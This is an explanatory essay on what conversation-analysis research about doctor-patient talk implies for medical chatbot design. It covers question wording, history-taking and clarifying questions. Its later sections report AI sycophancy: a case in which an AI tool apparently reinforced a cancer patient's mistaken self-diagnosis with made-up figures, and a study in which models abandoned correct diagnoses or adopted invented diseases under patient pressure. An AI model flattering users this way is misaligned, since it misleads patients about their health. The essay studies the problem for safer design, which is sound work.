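# What research on doctor-patient conversation implies for how medical chatbots should behave

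## What conversation analysts study in clinics, and what they could tell a chatbot's designers

Conversation analysts study recordings of naturally occurring talk, turn by turn, to find what each turn does and how the next speaker treats it. The field began at the University of California in the 1960s with everyday conversation, and since the early 1980s analysts have published studies of what doctors and patients say in the consulting room. Medical chatbots, whether general-purpose or specialised in medicine, use a large language model (a system that learns from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it) to talk with patients about their health. Their designers have to decide how they should ask, explain, recommend and comfort. Doctors face the same tasks, and analysts have four decades of findings on what follows when doctors do them in different ways.

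### An exchange about alcohol

An American internist is taking the history of a middle-aged woman who runs a restaurant, has high blood pressure and has recently gained weight. He asks whether she smokes, and she gives a brief no. Then he asks, "Alcohol use?" After a second, she answers, "moderate I'd say". He laughs a little as he asks her to define that. She laughs too and starts to say she doesn't get out of the restaurant very much, but he cuts in to ask whether she drinks daily. "Pardon?" she says. He repeats only the words "daily" and "or". She rejects the idea and says she goes out once a week.

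*Conversation Analysis*, a teaching chapter from the US National Institutes of Health, analyzes this exchange line by line. The doctor's first question has no verb, so it could be about whether she drinks or how much, and she can choose which to answer. Her "moderate" is a considered estimate, but it gives no amount. He treats it as insufficient by asking for a definition, and the laugh softens the criticism. Her remark about the restaurant doesn't define "moderate", but it conveys that she drinks in company, not at home alone or on the job.

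The patient's "Pardon?" is the most instructive turn. She and the doctor are sitting no more than two feet apart, so she has almost certainly heard him. He evidently thinks so too, because he repeats only two words, and someone who hadn't heard would need the whole question. She confirms it by starting to answer before he has finished. Her trouble is with the question's relevance, since she has just implied that she has few chances to drink and he has asked whether she does it every day. She begins her denial with "oh", which marks the question as out of place. Once he has the answer "once a week", he turns to the chart, writes, and closes the subject with a quiet "okay".

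This reading relies mainly on two principles. The first is that a turn makes some next action relevant, as a question makes an answer relevant. *Being in Place*, a study of the companions patients bring to a first cancer appointment, describes how participants treat an expected response as missing when it doesn't come, and may try to repair the gap, for instance by rewording the question. The second principle is that each turn shows how its speaker understood the one before, so an analyst can check an interpretation against what the participants did. A chatbot that responded to this patient's "Pardon?" by repeating its whole question would have missed her objection.

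### From single cases to counts

Conversation analysts study audio or video recordings of consultations that would have taken place anyway. Parry and Land (2013), in *Systematically reviewing and synthesizing evidence from conversation analytic and related discursive research*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers play the recordings repeatedly and collect every episode of what they are studying, such as patients resisting a proposed treatment. They transcribe those episodes, marking pacing, intonation, overlaps and silences timed to tenths of a second. Then they compare typical and atypical cases to find what a particular way of speaking does. Parry and Land concede that nobody can prove people behave the same with a camera running, but they see good reasons to trust the recordings in the respects that matter.

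Older studies of consultations sorted everything into categories and counted. *Problems and Prospects in the Study of Physician-Patient Interaction* (Heritage and Maynard, 2006) traces how the dominant scheme grew to 39 categories. Coders can apply it without a transcript, and so to very large numbers of visits, but it loses content and context. Under an early scheme, a coder who heard a patient ask "Doctor, am I going to die?" had to record it as either asking for an opinion or showing tension. Close readings of single visits avoid this problem, but critics can object that another observer might see something else or that the case may be atypical.

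Conversation analysts try to avoid both problems by working out what a practice does, case by case, before they code and count it. In an example from Heritage and Maynard, patients' answers to "What can I do for you today?" are on average four times as long as their answers to a question that already states the complaint, such as "Sore throat and runny nose for two days, huh?" The choice of question also affects how satisfied patients are with the doctor, regardless of how long they spend describing the problem.

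### The phases of a visit

A question's function depends on where it comes in the visit. A visit for a new, acute problem usually runs through an opening, the patient's presentation of the problem, history taking, physical examination, diagnosis, treatment recommendation and closing. American medicine has had this order since the 1880s. Medical schools teach it, and patients learn it from childhood. Many visits depart from it, but doctors and patients still use it to tell where they are in the visit and what should come next.

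The structure of a consultation is easiest to see when someone misjudges it. "How are you feeling?" suits a follow-up visit, because it asks about a problem the doctor already knows about. A patient who has come with a new problem has to correct the doctor before going on. Later phases differ in what they require of the patient. Doctors can move on from a diagnosis even if the patient says nothing, but a treatment recommendation normally needs some sign of acceptance. If the patient stays silent, the doctor may justify the recommendation further or even change the plan.

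Spagnolli, Cenzato and Gamberini (2023), in *Modeling the Conversation with Digital Health Assistants in Adherence Apps*, applied this structure to chatbots that remind patients to take their medicine and log their symptoms. A doctor has already diagnosed and prescribed, so only the opening, the history taking and the closing remain. But questions about symptoms ordinarily lead to a diagnosis and a remedy, so a patient who reports an acute symptom may wait for advice that the app will not give. Spagnolli and colleagues therefore advise designers to word the app's questions and acknowledgements so that they do not seem diagnostic. They drew this advice from the literature on doctors, with sample dialogues from one commercial app that offered users fixed replies, and did not test it on patients.

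A chatbot built on a language model can at least produce sentences that diagnose and recommend, but it cannot examine anyone. If it answers a patient's first message with an explanation and a list of treatments, it has gone from problem presentation to treatment without taking a history.

### How much evidence there is

Barnes and Woods (2024), in *Communication in Primary Healthcare*, searched for every conversation-analytic study of treatment for minor illness and of long-term conditions in primary care. They found 177, published between 1981 and 2022, from 16 countries and with data in 17 languages. About two thirds of the studies came from the United States (69) or the United Kingdom (52), and four of the 17 languages are varieties of English. Very few studies came from low- and middle-income countries. Older patients, children and people who lack the capacity to consent are also under-represented.

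Barnes and Woods group the findings into three themes. "Managing agendas" covers what gets discussed and who raises it. "Managing participation" covers how doctor and patient keep each other involved. Much of it concerns gaze, posture and the computer on the desk, which have no counterpart in a typed conversation. "Managing authority" covers who may say what is wrong and what should happen.

Practice varies between countries. When Danish patients brought up a further concern late in the visit, their doctors dealt with it every time. Korean patients rarely tried to raise one, and their doctors kept moving towards the end of the visit. A habit that seems common to all doctors may be specific to one health system, which matters for a chatbot used across health systems.

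Barnes and Woods did not assess the quality of the studies, so the figure of 177 shows how much analysts have examined but gives little indication of how reliable the findings are. Parry and Land argue that no single quality scale suits this kind of research and that reviewers should instead record each study's data, setting, participants and depth of analysis. That is sensible, but studies often leave out this information. Many report their patients' age and gender, but fewer report ethnicity or social position.

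### Question bias and two kinds of authority

Question bias is the way a question's wording favours one answer over another. Analysts call this the question's preference. *Preference* (Pillet-Shore, 2023) defines the term more broadly, as the way people time and design what they do whenever there are alternatives. Preference lies in the design of the talk and need not match anyone's wishes. "Any lung disease as far as you know?" favours "no" because of the word "any". NIH cites as evidence that people answer "no" more often to such questions than to the same questions with "some", and that doctors tend to use "any" for conditions they have no reason to suspect.

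Heritage, in an overview of doctors' questioning, argues that doctors by default word their questions to favour the answer that means no problem. In routine history taking this is mostly harmless, even kind, since a question worded the other way would suggest that the doctor expected bad news. It is much more likely to do harm when doctors ask about suicide risk, and a British study in Barnes and Woods's review found that those questions also tended to favour a no-problem answer. Because the bias is in the wording, a designer can look for it in a chatbot's transcripts, though patients may not feel the same pressure from a chatbot.

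Epistemic authority is the recognised right to say what is true, for instance what illness someone has. Heritage (2026), in *Epistemic Authority*, stresses that others must see this authority as settled and legitimate, and that people show it in how flatly they assert things. In his example, a neighbour praises a family to its grandmother and adds "ar'n't they", which defers to the grandmother as the person with the better claim to know. In the clinic, the doctor has the better claim to know whether a cough is bronchitis, and the patient to know how long it has kept her awake. These claims can conflict, as when a patient's experience of a symptom does not fit the doctor's account of it.

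Deontic authority is the recognised right to say what should be done. A doctor exercises it when telling a patient to stop taking a drug and expecting her to stop. *Deontic authority* (Stevanovic, 2023) describes authority as a relation between the person who has it, the person who accepts it and the field in which it holds, so a person can't gain it just by claiming it. People can also try to give it away. *It's your choice to make* (Toerien, 2026) examines British neurology consultations in which clinician and patient each tried to hand the decision to the other. Clinicians did this to let a patient make a choice that others might think unwise, to mark a decision as not a medical one, and sometimes to keep pursuing the option they had recommended.

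That last use should make designers wary of stock phrases. A chatbot that ends every recommendation with a reminder that the decision is the user's may still be steering that decision. A disclaimer that it is not a doctor also does not remove its epistemic authority if the user believes what it says anyway.

### Where a chatbot's manner comes from

Developers shape a modern chatbot's answers through training and instructions rather than by scripting its sentences. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, from which it picks up medical knowledge and the different ways people write about illness, from textbooks to internet forums. People, or other models standing in for them, then score or compare its answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer that rate well more likely. Finally, whoever deploys the chatbot can write standing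 instructions that the model receives before the patient's first message, for example to keep replies short or to tell patients to call an ambulance in an emergency.

The ratings are one source of sycophancy, in which a model shifts towards what the user believes or wants without evidence that warrants it. Suppose a man is convinced that his headaches come from his new glasses. He may well prefer a reply that agrees with him to one that asks about his blood pressure, and if he is the rater, he will score the reply he prefers higher. A neutral rater without medical training can tell whether an answer is pleasant and fluent more easily than whether it is right. An automated rater trained on human preferences can pick up the same bias. Doctors have a similar problem. The research on antibiotics traced needless prescriptions to what doctors thought parents wanted.

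A rater judges whether a reply seems good, while a conversation analyst looks at what the patient did next. Most raters would probably approve of a doctor asking "Any questions?", which professional training widely recommends. In American recordings that Barnes and Woods cite, doctors asked questions of this kind in 58 of 407 visits, and patients said yes only 7% of the time.

### From a finding to a behavioural target

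A behavioural target is a checkable statement of how a chatbot should act at a given point in a conversation, such as "Open with a question that lets patients describe the problem in their own words." How well research supports a target depends on the kind of study behind it, and most research on consultations fits into three grades.

A **description** shows what a practice does. The reading of "Pardon?" and the finding that "any" favours a "no" answer are both descriptions. Descriptions can be very secure because the participants' own reactions support them, but they don't establish whether anyone is better off.

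An **association** links a practice to an outcome across many cases, which suggests that the practice helps. One example is the finding that patients are more satisfied after an open first question. Another comes from a study of American insurance reviews, described by Heritage and Maynard, in which doctors telephoned other doctors to approve or refuse ear surgery for children. When the reviewer opened the call as if consulting a colleague, the odds of approval were three times as high as when he opened by asking for missing information. The link remained after adjustment for other influences, but adjustment cannot fully rule out the possibility that reviewers who already leaned towards approval opened more warmly.

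A **trial** can show whether a practice helps, because researchers change the practice and compare the results. Trials are scarce. Barnes and Woods name two primary care interventions centred on conversation analysis: an experiment on the wording of one question and a randomised trial of training to reduce antibiotic prescribing.

No grade sets a target by itself, since somebody still has to decide whether to aim for better health, better understanding, or more say for the patient. In one study, Korean doctors mostly opened by asking where it hurt, which was associated with shorter accounts from patients and an earlier start on the history. An American-style open question is associated with longer accounts. The recordings can't show which is better. A clinic with a full waiting room might reasonably prefer short accounts, but there is less reason to prefer them for a chatbot, which has no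 queue. The aims can also conflict. A way of recommending treatment that gets more patients to agree is good for their health if the treatment is right, but bad for their autonomy if it works by making refusal awkward.

So the target about opening questions should come with two caveats. The evidence for it is an association found in American primary care, and it rests on a judgement that a fuller account is worth the patient's extra time.

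## Getting the whole problem told: the "some" or "any" experiment

An open first question draws a fuller account of the complaint a patient names first, but it does much less to bring out other concerns. Between 40% and a little over 60% of primary care patients bring more than one concern, depending on who counts and how, yet "What can I do for you today?" usually gets just one. Robinson, Tate and Heritage (2016) report in *Agenda-setting revisited* that patients in American visits tend to have about 20 seconds to present that complaint before the doctor starts taking a history of it. Other concerns tend to come up late, when there is little time for them, or never. A patient who goes home without mentioning a second problem may get worse, worry about it, or have to pay for another visit.

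### One word, twenty doctors

*Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) tested whether one extra question would help, and whether its wording mattered. The researchers recruited 20 family physicians, half in Los Angeles County and half in a midsized Pennsylvania town, and 224 patients with an acute problem. Before the visit, each patient listed their concerns on a survey. The researchers filmed the visit and counted a listed concern as unmet if it wasn't dealt with during the visit.

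Each physician first saw four patients in the usual way, as a control. The researchers then randomly assigned each physician one of two questions to ask after the patient had presented the main concern. One group asked, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?", the version textbooks recommend. The other group asked the same question with "something else" in place of "anything else". Each physician watched a short educational video about the assigned question, then asked it in about seven more visits.

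*Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary from the US agency that funded the experiment, reports that 37% of the patients with more than one concern in the control visits left with an unmet concern that was not trivial, and that doctors had asked fewer than 5% of these patients whether there was more. The "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns relative to the control visits. The odds ratio was 0.154, which would bring 37% down to about 8%. The "anything" question did not differ significantly from asking nothing (p = .122). Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything".

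The word "any" biases a question towards the answer "no", which would explain the difference. English speakers say "I don't have any pain" and "I have some pain", and rarely swap the two words. A patient who is unsure whether a sore shoulder is worth the doctor's time can take this bias as a hint not to mention the shoulder.

Neither question made visits longer or led patients to raise more concerns that were missing from their lists, though doctors may fear that a question leaning towards "yes" will make patients search for complaints and visits run over.

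The researchers randomised doctors, so the comparison between the two words rests on only about ten doctors a side. All the control visits came before the video, which may have made doctors more attentive in general. The p-value of .122 for "anything" doesn't rule out a benefit. More than half of the patients with several concerns said yes to that question, and a study of 20 doctors could easily miss a modest effect.

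### The British trial

Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, including Heritage, tested the two words in southern England in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns* (2018). They randomised 21 GPs to ask "Are there any other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", to ask the same question with "some" in place of "any", or to carry on as usual, and recruited 320 patients. The choice of word made no apparent difference to the number of concerns patients raised or to their satisfaction.

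The question had little room to improve matters, because only nine of the 252 patients with complete questionnaires reported leaving without raising something they had planned to raise: three in the control group, four in the "some" group and two in the "any" group. In about half of the visits without the new question, patients brought up a further issue, or said they had a list, before the GP asked. The patients were volunteers, and more than four in five reported high health literacy. British patients also pay nothing to see a GP, which may make them readier to speak up. The British study also differed from the American one in including long-standing problems, relying on patients' own reports of what they had discussed, and using a sentence that is less natural English than "Is there something else?" It was a feasibility study, meant to find out whether a larger trial was worth running,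 so it can't overturn the American result, but it doesn't support the idea that "some" works everywhere.

The evidence for asking early is stronger. Stuart, Leydon and colleagues coded 185 of the same videos for *The elicitation and management of multiple health concerns in GP consultations* (2018). GPs in the control group asked about further concerns during the opening in 5 of 78 consultations, while trained GPs nearly always did. Patients of the trained GPs tended to bring up their extra concerns at the start. Of the 90 concerns that patients volunteered late, during talk about treatment, 65 came from the control group. Again the wording made no detectable difference, though the numbers were small.

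A chatbot's developer can act on this without settling the argument over "some". The evidence is stronger for asking early than for the choice of word, and using "something" instead of "anything" takes no extra effort.

### Opening and closing questions in ordinary visits

The evidence for open questions at the start of a visit is weaker, because nobody in these studies assigned doctors to ask them. In a study of 28 physicians and 142 patients, Robinson and Heritage (2006) found that patients rated doctors who opened with a general question as better listeners than doctors who asked them to confirm a known complaint (p = .028). The result is modest, and doctors who open with a general question may also listen better in other ways.

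Robinson, Tate and Heritage studied questions later in the visit by coding 407 American visits with 85 doctors, including some control visits from the 2007 experiment. In 131 visits (32%), the doctor asked something that could have brought out a further concern. Questions like "Any questions?" rarely got a yes. All but one of them came after the doctor had finished taking the history, and the four patients who did raise something only said more about the complaint they had already presented.

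Questions about concerns worked better, especially early in the visit. Of the 22 that doctors asked before the end of the history, 11 led the patient to raise something, which in seven cases was a new medical problem. Of the 51 asked later, 12 led the patient to raise something. Only three of all 131 questions came right after the patient had presented the main problem, which is where textbooks place them. In 25 visits the doctor asked again later, and no patient added anything. Asking seems to be largely a personal habit, since 34 of the 85 doctors never asked in any recorded visit and eight asked in every one.

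Doctors' behaviour at the end of a visit makes a late question even less effective. Barnes and Woods describe American recordings in which doctors asked "Any other concerns?" while typing into the record, without looking at the patient, or while getting up to go. Patients reasonably took this as the end of the visit. Those with another concern often waited for an opening, such as when the doctor's attention lapsed or the visit began to close, and whether the concern was discussed then depended on the doctor. When a chatbot ends a long answer with "Let me know if you have any questions", both the wording and the placement are the least likely to draw out another concern.

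Even a well-timed question about other concerns can miss a problem. Robinson and Heritage analysed 144 American visits in *How patients understand physicians' solicitations of additional concerns* (2016) and found that these questions steer patients towards new problems and away from ones a doctor has already diagnosed. A woman with diabetes whose feet have been numb for a month may say "no" when asked about other concerns, because she doesn't think of her diabetes as a new concern.

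### What people leave out when they type

Chatbot users also leave things out, which is the first condition for these findings to apply to chatbots. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study led from Oxford, provides the clearest evidence. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a sensible person ought to consider. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in these scenarios, decide what to do and name the conditions they had in mind. Each participant used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home,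 mostly an internet search.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at identifying what might be wrong.

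The transcripts show that some users left out relevant information when they described the problem, and that users also lost correct information from the model's replies. A better question can repair only the first loss. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the whole scenario. In 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 users opened with only part of the relevant information, and only seven of those added symptoms later. Models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were barely better than chance at keeping the right ones.

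The participants were healthy people working from a written description, and the models dated from 2024. Someone in pain may say more, or may be too frightened to speak clearly. Newer models may get more information from their users, but greater medical knowledge alone wouldn't be enough, since these models already identified the right condition 95% of the time when they had the facts.

### Chatbots that ask before they answer

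Context-seeking means asking for missing information before or while answering, and chatbots don't reliably do it unprompted. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google with 163 Americans who brought their own health questions. In the largest, 130 people used both an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a version the researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions. The ordinary model's first reply contained no question in 90% of conversations. The trained version asked clarifying questions in 88% of its first replies, and people with symptoms talked with it for about five turns, compared with about three for the ordinary model.

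Participants rated the questioning version as more helpful and better tailored to them. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference on efficiency or on which one they would use next time. The researchers measured what people thought of the conversations, not whether they ended up better informed. The two versions also had different screen layouts, which may explain some of the difference in ratings.

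The smaller studies are more useful to a designer. In one, a prototype had to ask at least four questions before it answered, and eight of ten participants preferred it to a version that answered at once. In the next study, another prototype gave long answers with questions in the middle or at the end, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. Several participants had skimmed past the questions, and one took them for rhetorical questions to think about in private. The researchers then moved the provisional answer to a side panel and left only the questions in the main conversation.

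AMIE, a Google system for medical conversations, takes in the main complaint and then asks questions based on the diagnoses it is considering and what it still doesn't know. Before it offers any assessment, it summarises what it has understood and invites corrections. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a Boston clinic with 100 adults who had an urgent care appointment within the next five days. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety. The eventual diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%.

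So a chatbot can take a usable history from real patients, at least under supervision. The study didn't compare AMIE with a chatbot that asked differently, so it can't show which part of AMIE's method made the history usable. It also excluded patients with mental health problems or more than one main complaint. Those limits are sensible in a first clinical test, but they leave out patients with several concerns, for whom Heritage, Robinson and colleagues designed their question.

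### A single vague symptom

Suppose a 61-year-old man types, "I've been really tired lately." He also gets out of breath on the stairs. He has taken ibuprofen every day for months for a bad knee, and this week his stools have been black, which he blames on something he ate. Together these suggest stomach bleeding, and he needs urgent medical care.

If the chatbot gave a long answer immediately, it would cover poor sleep, stress, anaemia, thyroid trouble, diabetes and depression. Even if all of it were correct and it listed black stools as a warning sign, he would have to recognise which parts applied to him. The Oxford-led study suggests that people are bad at this, so he may well blame stress and go to bed earlier.

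The chatbot could instead send a dozen questions in one message, covering sleep, weight, mood, snoring, thirst, medicines, bleeding and so on. A doctor would want most of those answers, and two of the questions would bear directly on his problem. But he has to type the replies on a phone, and Sayres and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found even double-barrelled questions hard to answer briefly. He might answer the first three and skip the one about his stools because it seems unrelated to being tired. This is a guess, since none of these studies compared sending many questions at once with sending single questions, but designers could easily test it.

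The third option is to ask him only to say more about the tiredness. He writes that it has lasted a month and that climbing stairs leaves him out of breath. The chatbot then asks, "Is there something else you want to sort out today?" He says his knee is still bad and the ibuprofen has started to upset his stomach. The chatbot now has a reason to ask directly about black stools. When he says yes, it stops taking the history and tells him to get urgent care.

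The conversation might not go so well. People tend to leave out old problems like the knee when asked about other concerns, so it would be safer to add "including anything you've had for a while". The patient might also say no. The 2007 experiment showed that the "something" question brings out separate concerns that patients had already planned to raise, but it didn't test whether the question brings out symptoms whose importance they haven't recognised. Here it works because he thinks of his knee as a separate matter, but the chatbot has to ask a specific question to find the bleeding. The two open questions help the chatbot decide what to ask about, but they can't replace the rest of the history.

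### The target and its costs

When a user reports a symptom and nothing suggests an emergency, a reasonable target is for the chatbot to ask one open question before explaining anything. It would then ask once whether there is something else, including old problems. After that, it would ask specific questions a few at a time, placed where the user can't miss them. The 2007 trial supports the "something else" question for American doctors and their patients, and recordings from both countries support asking it early. The recommendation to ask it only once rests on the 25 failed repeats, and those patients may have had nothing left to say. Applying any of this to chatbots is an inference, since the chatbot studies show that missing information is a problem but did not test whether these questions solve it.

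The target should not apply to every health question. Someone who asks what a vaccine protects against needs an answer, and being asked for more about their situation would only irritate them. In Google's studies, the people who preferred the ordinary model tended to have questions like this.

The most serious risk of asking questions first is delay. If the first message describes crushing chest pain, the chatbot has to tell the user to call an ambulance before it asks anything. Ambiguous messages are harder to handle. In the Oxford-led study, two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. For a bad headache, an open question would take up time the user may not have. A chatbot could instead address the most important factor first, telling the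 user to call an ambulance now if the pain came on suddenly and otherwise to describe it.

Each question also gives users another chance to leave, and those who leave before the answer get nothing. The existing studies are a poor guide to how often this would happen, because their participants had more reason to stay than ordinary users do. Participants in Google's largest study were told to spend at least three minutes with each chatbot. AMIE's patients were paid $25 (later $50) and chatted during a video call while a physician watched. A chatbot could compromise by giving a short provisional answer alongside its first question, as Google's side panel did, though users who get an answer straight away may see less point in giving further details.

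Developers also can't count on a one-line instruction to produce good questions. Sayres and colleagues cite research in which models performed worse when told to ask clarifying questions, and their own version needed further training as well as instructions. Developers who try the target should therefore count both the new concerns that questions bring out and the users who leave after each one. If a second question drives away more users than it helps, the chatbot should answer sooner.

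## When the patient already has a diagnosis in mind

Some people bring a chatbot a diagnosis as well as symptoms. Joe Riley, a retired neuroscientist in Seattle, had chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer that often progresses slowly. In August 2024 his oncologist told him it was time to start treatment, but Riley wanted to think about it. At his next visit he was convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which the leukaemia turns aggressive, and that the recommended treatment would make it worse. His laboratory tests and scans showed no sign of it. *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, describes how he had been asking several AI tools about his cancer. His favourite was Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers and cites sources.

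In the summer of 2025 Riley sent his oncologist a Perplexity report to justify refusing treatment. His son Ben forwarded it to two researchers whose work it cited. One of them, David Bond, found that it relied on barely relevant studies and gave percentages that seemed to be made up, and he couldn't recognise its summary of his own research. Both researchers urged Riley to listen to his oncologist. Riley agreed to treatment only when his health was failing, but by then he was too frail to continue it, and he died that December.

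Ben Riley doesn't think AI killed his father. In his essay *The role of AI in the death of my father*, he writes that his father feared hospitals and might well have found other research to justify staying away. It is also unclear where his father's mistaken idea came from. Riley writes that his father got it from Perplexity, but *The Patient Is Always Right* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) opens with the case as an example of sycophancy, in which the AI reinforced what his father believed despite the evidence. Either way, the usual advice to check a chatbot's sources didn't protect him, because he often read the papers it cited and still missed that they didn't support its claims.

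### How patients suggest a diagnosis

Riley was unusually direct. In recorded consultations, patients tend to be cautious when offering a candidate diagnosis, their own suggestion of what may be wrong. In *Doing attributions in medical interaction*, Gill (1998) found that patients at an American internal medicine clinic spoke with authority about what they had experienced but not about its cause. They played down what they knew and worded their explanations so that the doctor didn't have to stop and assess them. A candidate diagnosis may also be hard to recognize. In *Lay diagnosis in interaction*, ten Have (2008) uses the related term "lay diagnosis" for anything a patient says that could contribute to the diagnosis.

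*How Patients Handle Lay Diagnoses during Medical Consultations* (Pomerantz, 2002) describes two men whose cases show the benefits and drawbacks of this caution. The first has had watery eyes, a cough and trouble breathing for months. He starts to say he might have allergies, breaks off, and says he doesn't know whether he is developing allergies or has a cold. But he has a firm view. When the doctor asks about pets, he says he is "blaming the cat, of course", and during the examination he jokes about getting a doctor's note to have the cat removed.

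He and his wife seem to disagree about the cause, and Pomerantz suggests that he first offered two explanations to be fair to both sides. He may also have wanted an opinion that his own view hadn't influenced. Once he reveals his view, the doctor treats him as a less reliable witness. She tells him to be as open-minded as possible before she asks whether he feels worse near the cat.

The second man has had burning pains around his chest, and his father and uncle both had bypass surgery. He describes what he ate and drank before the pains and mentions that he has just played three hours of volleyball without discomfort. Then he asks, "should I be concerned more about heart?" Pomerantz argues that the man was hoping for a no. The doctor answers "Sure", apparently because she thinks he is asking whether his worry is reasonable. When he brings up his family history again later, she tells him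 that his symptoms sound more like a stomach or bowel problem than a heart problem.

A chatbot inclined to agree with its users would do badly with this man, because the wording of his question favours the answer he fears. Other patients describe a serious illness as unlikely while letting some worry show, as Pomerantz and colleagues found in another study that Barnes and Woods cite. Some never mention the serious illness. Gill, Pomerantz and Denvir (2010), in *Preemptive resistance*, describe patients who bring up a harmless explanation and then give evidence against it. A woman might say that she blamed her headaches on a new pillow but still had them when she slept at her sister's. She has given the doctor a reason to consider a more serious cause without mentioning a brain tumour.

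### Why doctors let these ideas drop

When a patient offers a tentative explanation in the middle of a story, the doctor is under less pressure to respond than if the patient had asked a direct question. The doctor can smoothly continue the conversation by asking about other symptoms. This is often reasonable, because a doctor who hasn't examined the patient has little basis for an opinion. But it becomes a problem if the doctor never returns to the idea. Gill and Maynard, whom Barnes and Woods quote, warn that doctors "may leave patients' explanations unassessed or even unacknowledged". Patients can then go home with a diagnosis but no way of knowing whether the doctor considered their own explanation.

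Ten Have recorded a Dutch doctor who did return to the patient's idea. At the start of the visit, the patient says, "I think I may have something like a cold", and mentions having tried a treatment for muscular pain. After the physical examination, the doctor uses the findings to rule out a respiratory infection, and later adds that a muscular cause is plausible "after all". The doctor addressed both of the patient's ideas, even though the patient had only implied the muscular one by mentioning the treatment.

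Similarly, doctors in Finnish recordings from the 1990s were more likely to explain the evidence for a diagnosis when it might conflict with what the patient thought. These findings describe good practice, but neither of the two interventions that Barnes and Woods mention tested it. We therefore don't yet know whether patients do better when a doctor takes up their idea.

A chatbot has less reason than a doctor to postpone assessing the patient's proposed diagnosis. A doctor can return to the idea after the examination, but a typed conversation has no examination. If the chatbot's first assessment leaves the idea out, nothing later in the conversation will prompt the chatbot to return to it.

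### Nine models and an insistent patient

Doctors tend to neglect a patient's idea of what is wrong, while language models are prone to accept it too readily. To measure this tendency in models, Manoranjan and colleagues rewrote 1,391 diagnostic cases as first-person accounts, 527 from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 864 from longer and harder case reports. Nine models in the role of doctor each read a case and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. Another model then played a patient who insisted on a diagnosis, pushing back three times without adding any symptom or test result. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted any shift towards the patient's belief as sycophancy.

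The patient's belief came in five levels. It could be the correct diagnosis, a wrong but closely related one, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". The patient also had one of four personas:

- an anxious person who had been reading health forums
- someone who couldn't face the model's diagnosis and wanted a milder one
- someone who said that other AI systems disagreed
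- someone who claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had repeatedly dismissed

Two control personas named no diagnosis. One accepted the assessment and asked practical questions, and the other said only that something didn't feel right.

On average, the models made the patient's wrong belief their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was close to the truth. These averages leave out the unrelated organs, which the models never listed as diagnoses. The models also often switched to a third diagnosis that the patient hadn't suggested, so the leading diagnosis changed in 42.7% of conversations overall. A model that rejects the patient's belief can therefore seem firm even though it has dropped its original diagnosis.

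The two closed models were the free versions of the most widely used chat assistants at the time of the study. They resisted wrong beliefs better than most, but a vague objection still changed their diagnosis about half the time or more:

| Result after three messages from the patient | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted a wrong belief close to the truth | 10.7% | 15.7% |
| Adopted an invented disease | 0% | 2.8% |
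| Changed its leading diagnosis when the belief was close to the truth | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient only disagreed | 48.4% | 63.3% |
| Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient only asked practical questions | 7.8% | 20.2% |

Some of the open models readily accepted invented diseases. Google's Gemma-3-27B did so in half the conversations, and MedGemma-27B, a version with extra medical training, in about a quarter. In one example, a man who has worked in glass manufacturing for 20 years has a chest X-ray that suggests silicosis, a lung disease caused by dust. Gemma puts silicosis at the top of its list of diagnoses. The man says that silicosis would destroy his life and asks whether he could have "Vorliera syndrome" instead, which sounds "less final". Gemma immediately moves the invented disease to the top of the list and keeps it there.

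Across all nine models, disagreement alone changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations. Only the rare-disease persona changed it more often, in 85.7%. The models also adopted that persona's belief in 43.0% of conversations, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three. For eight of the nine models, at least 70% of the changes in diagnosis followed the first objection.

Some reconsideration is reasonable, since the models were often wrong to begin with. On the exam-style cases, Claude Sonnet 5's first choice matched the official answer only 60.3% of the time. But accuracy fell for every model and every kind of wrong belief, and it should have held steady or risen if objections had only prompted a more careful look at the facts. After three messages arguing for a closely related diagnosis, accuracy had dropped to 48.9% for Sonnet 5 and from 43.4% to 31.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

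The exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary use, because the simulated patients used clinical terms that few real patients would know and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable, because each condition used the same models and cases.

### Patients who were right

Resisting a patient's suggestions is useful only if the model can still recognise a good one. When the patient named the correct diagnosis, eight of the nine models adopted it more often than they adopted any wrong belief, so most of them responded to whether the belief was correct. But the models differed widely in how often a patient's correct suggestion led them to change a wrong diagnosis. On the exam-style cases, Claude Sonnet 5 switched from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one in 6.7% of conversations, while Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did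 so in 51.9%.

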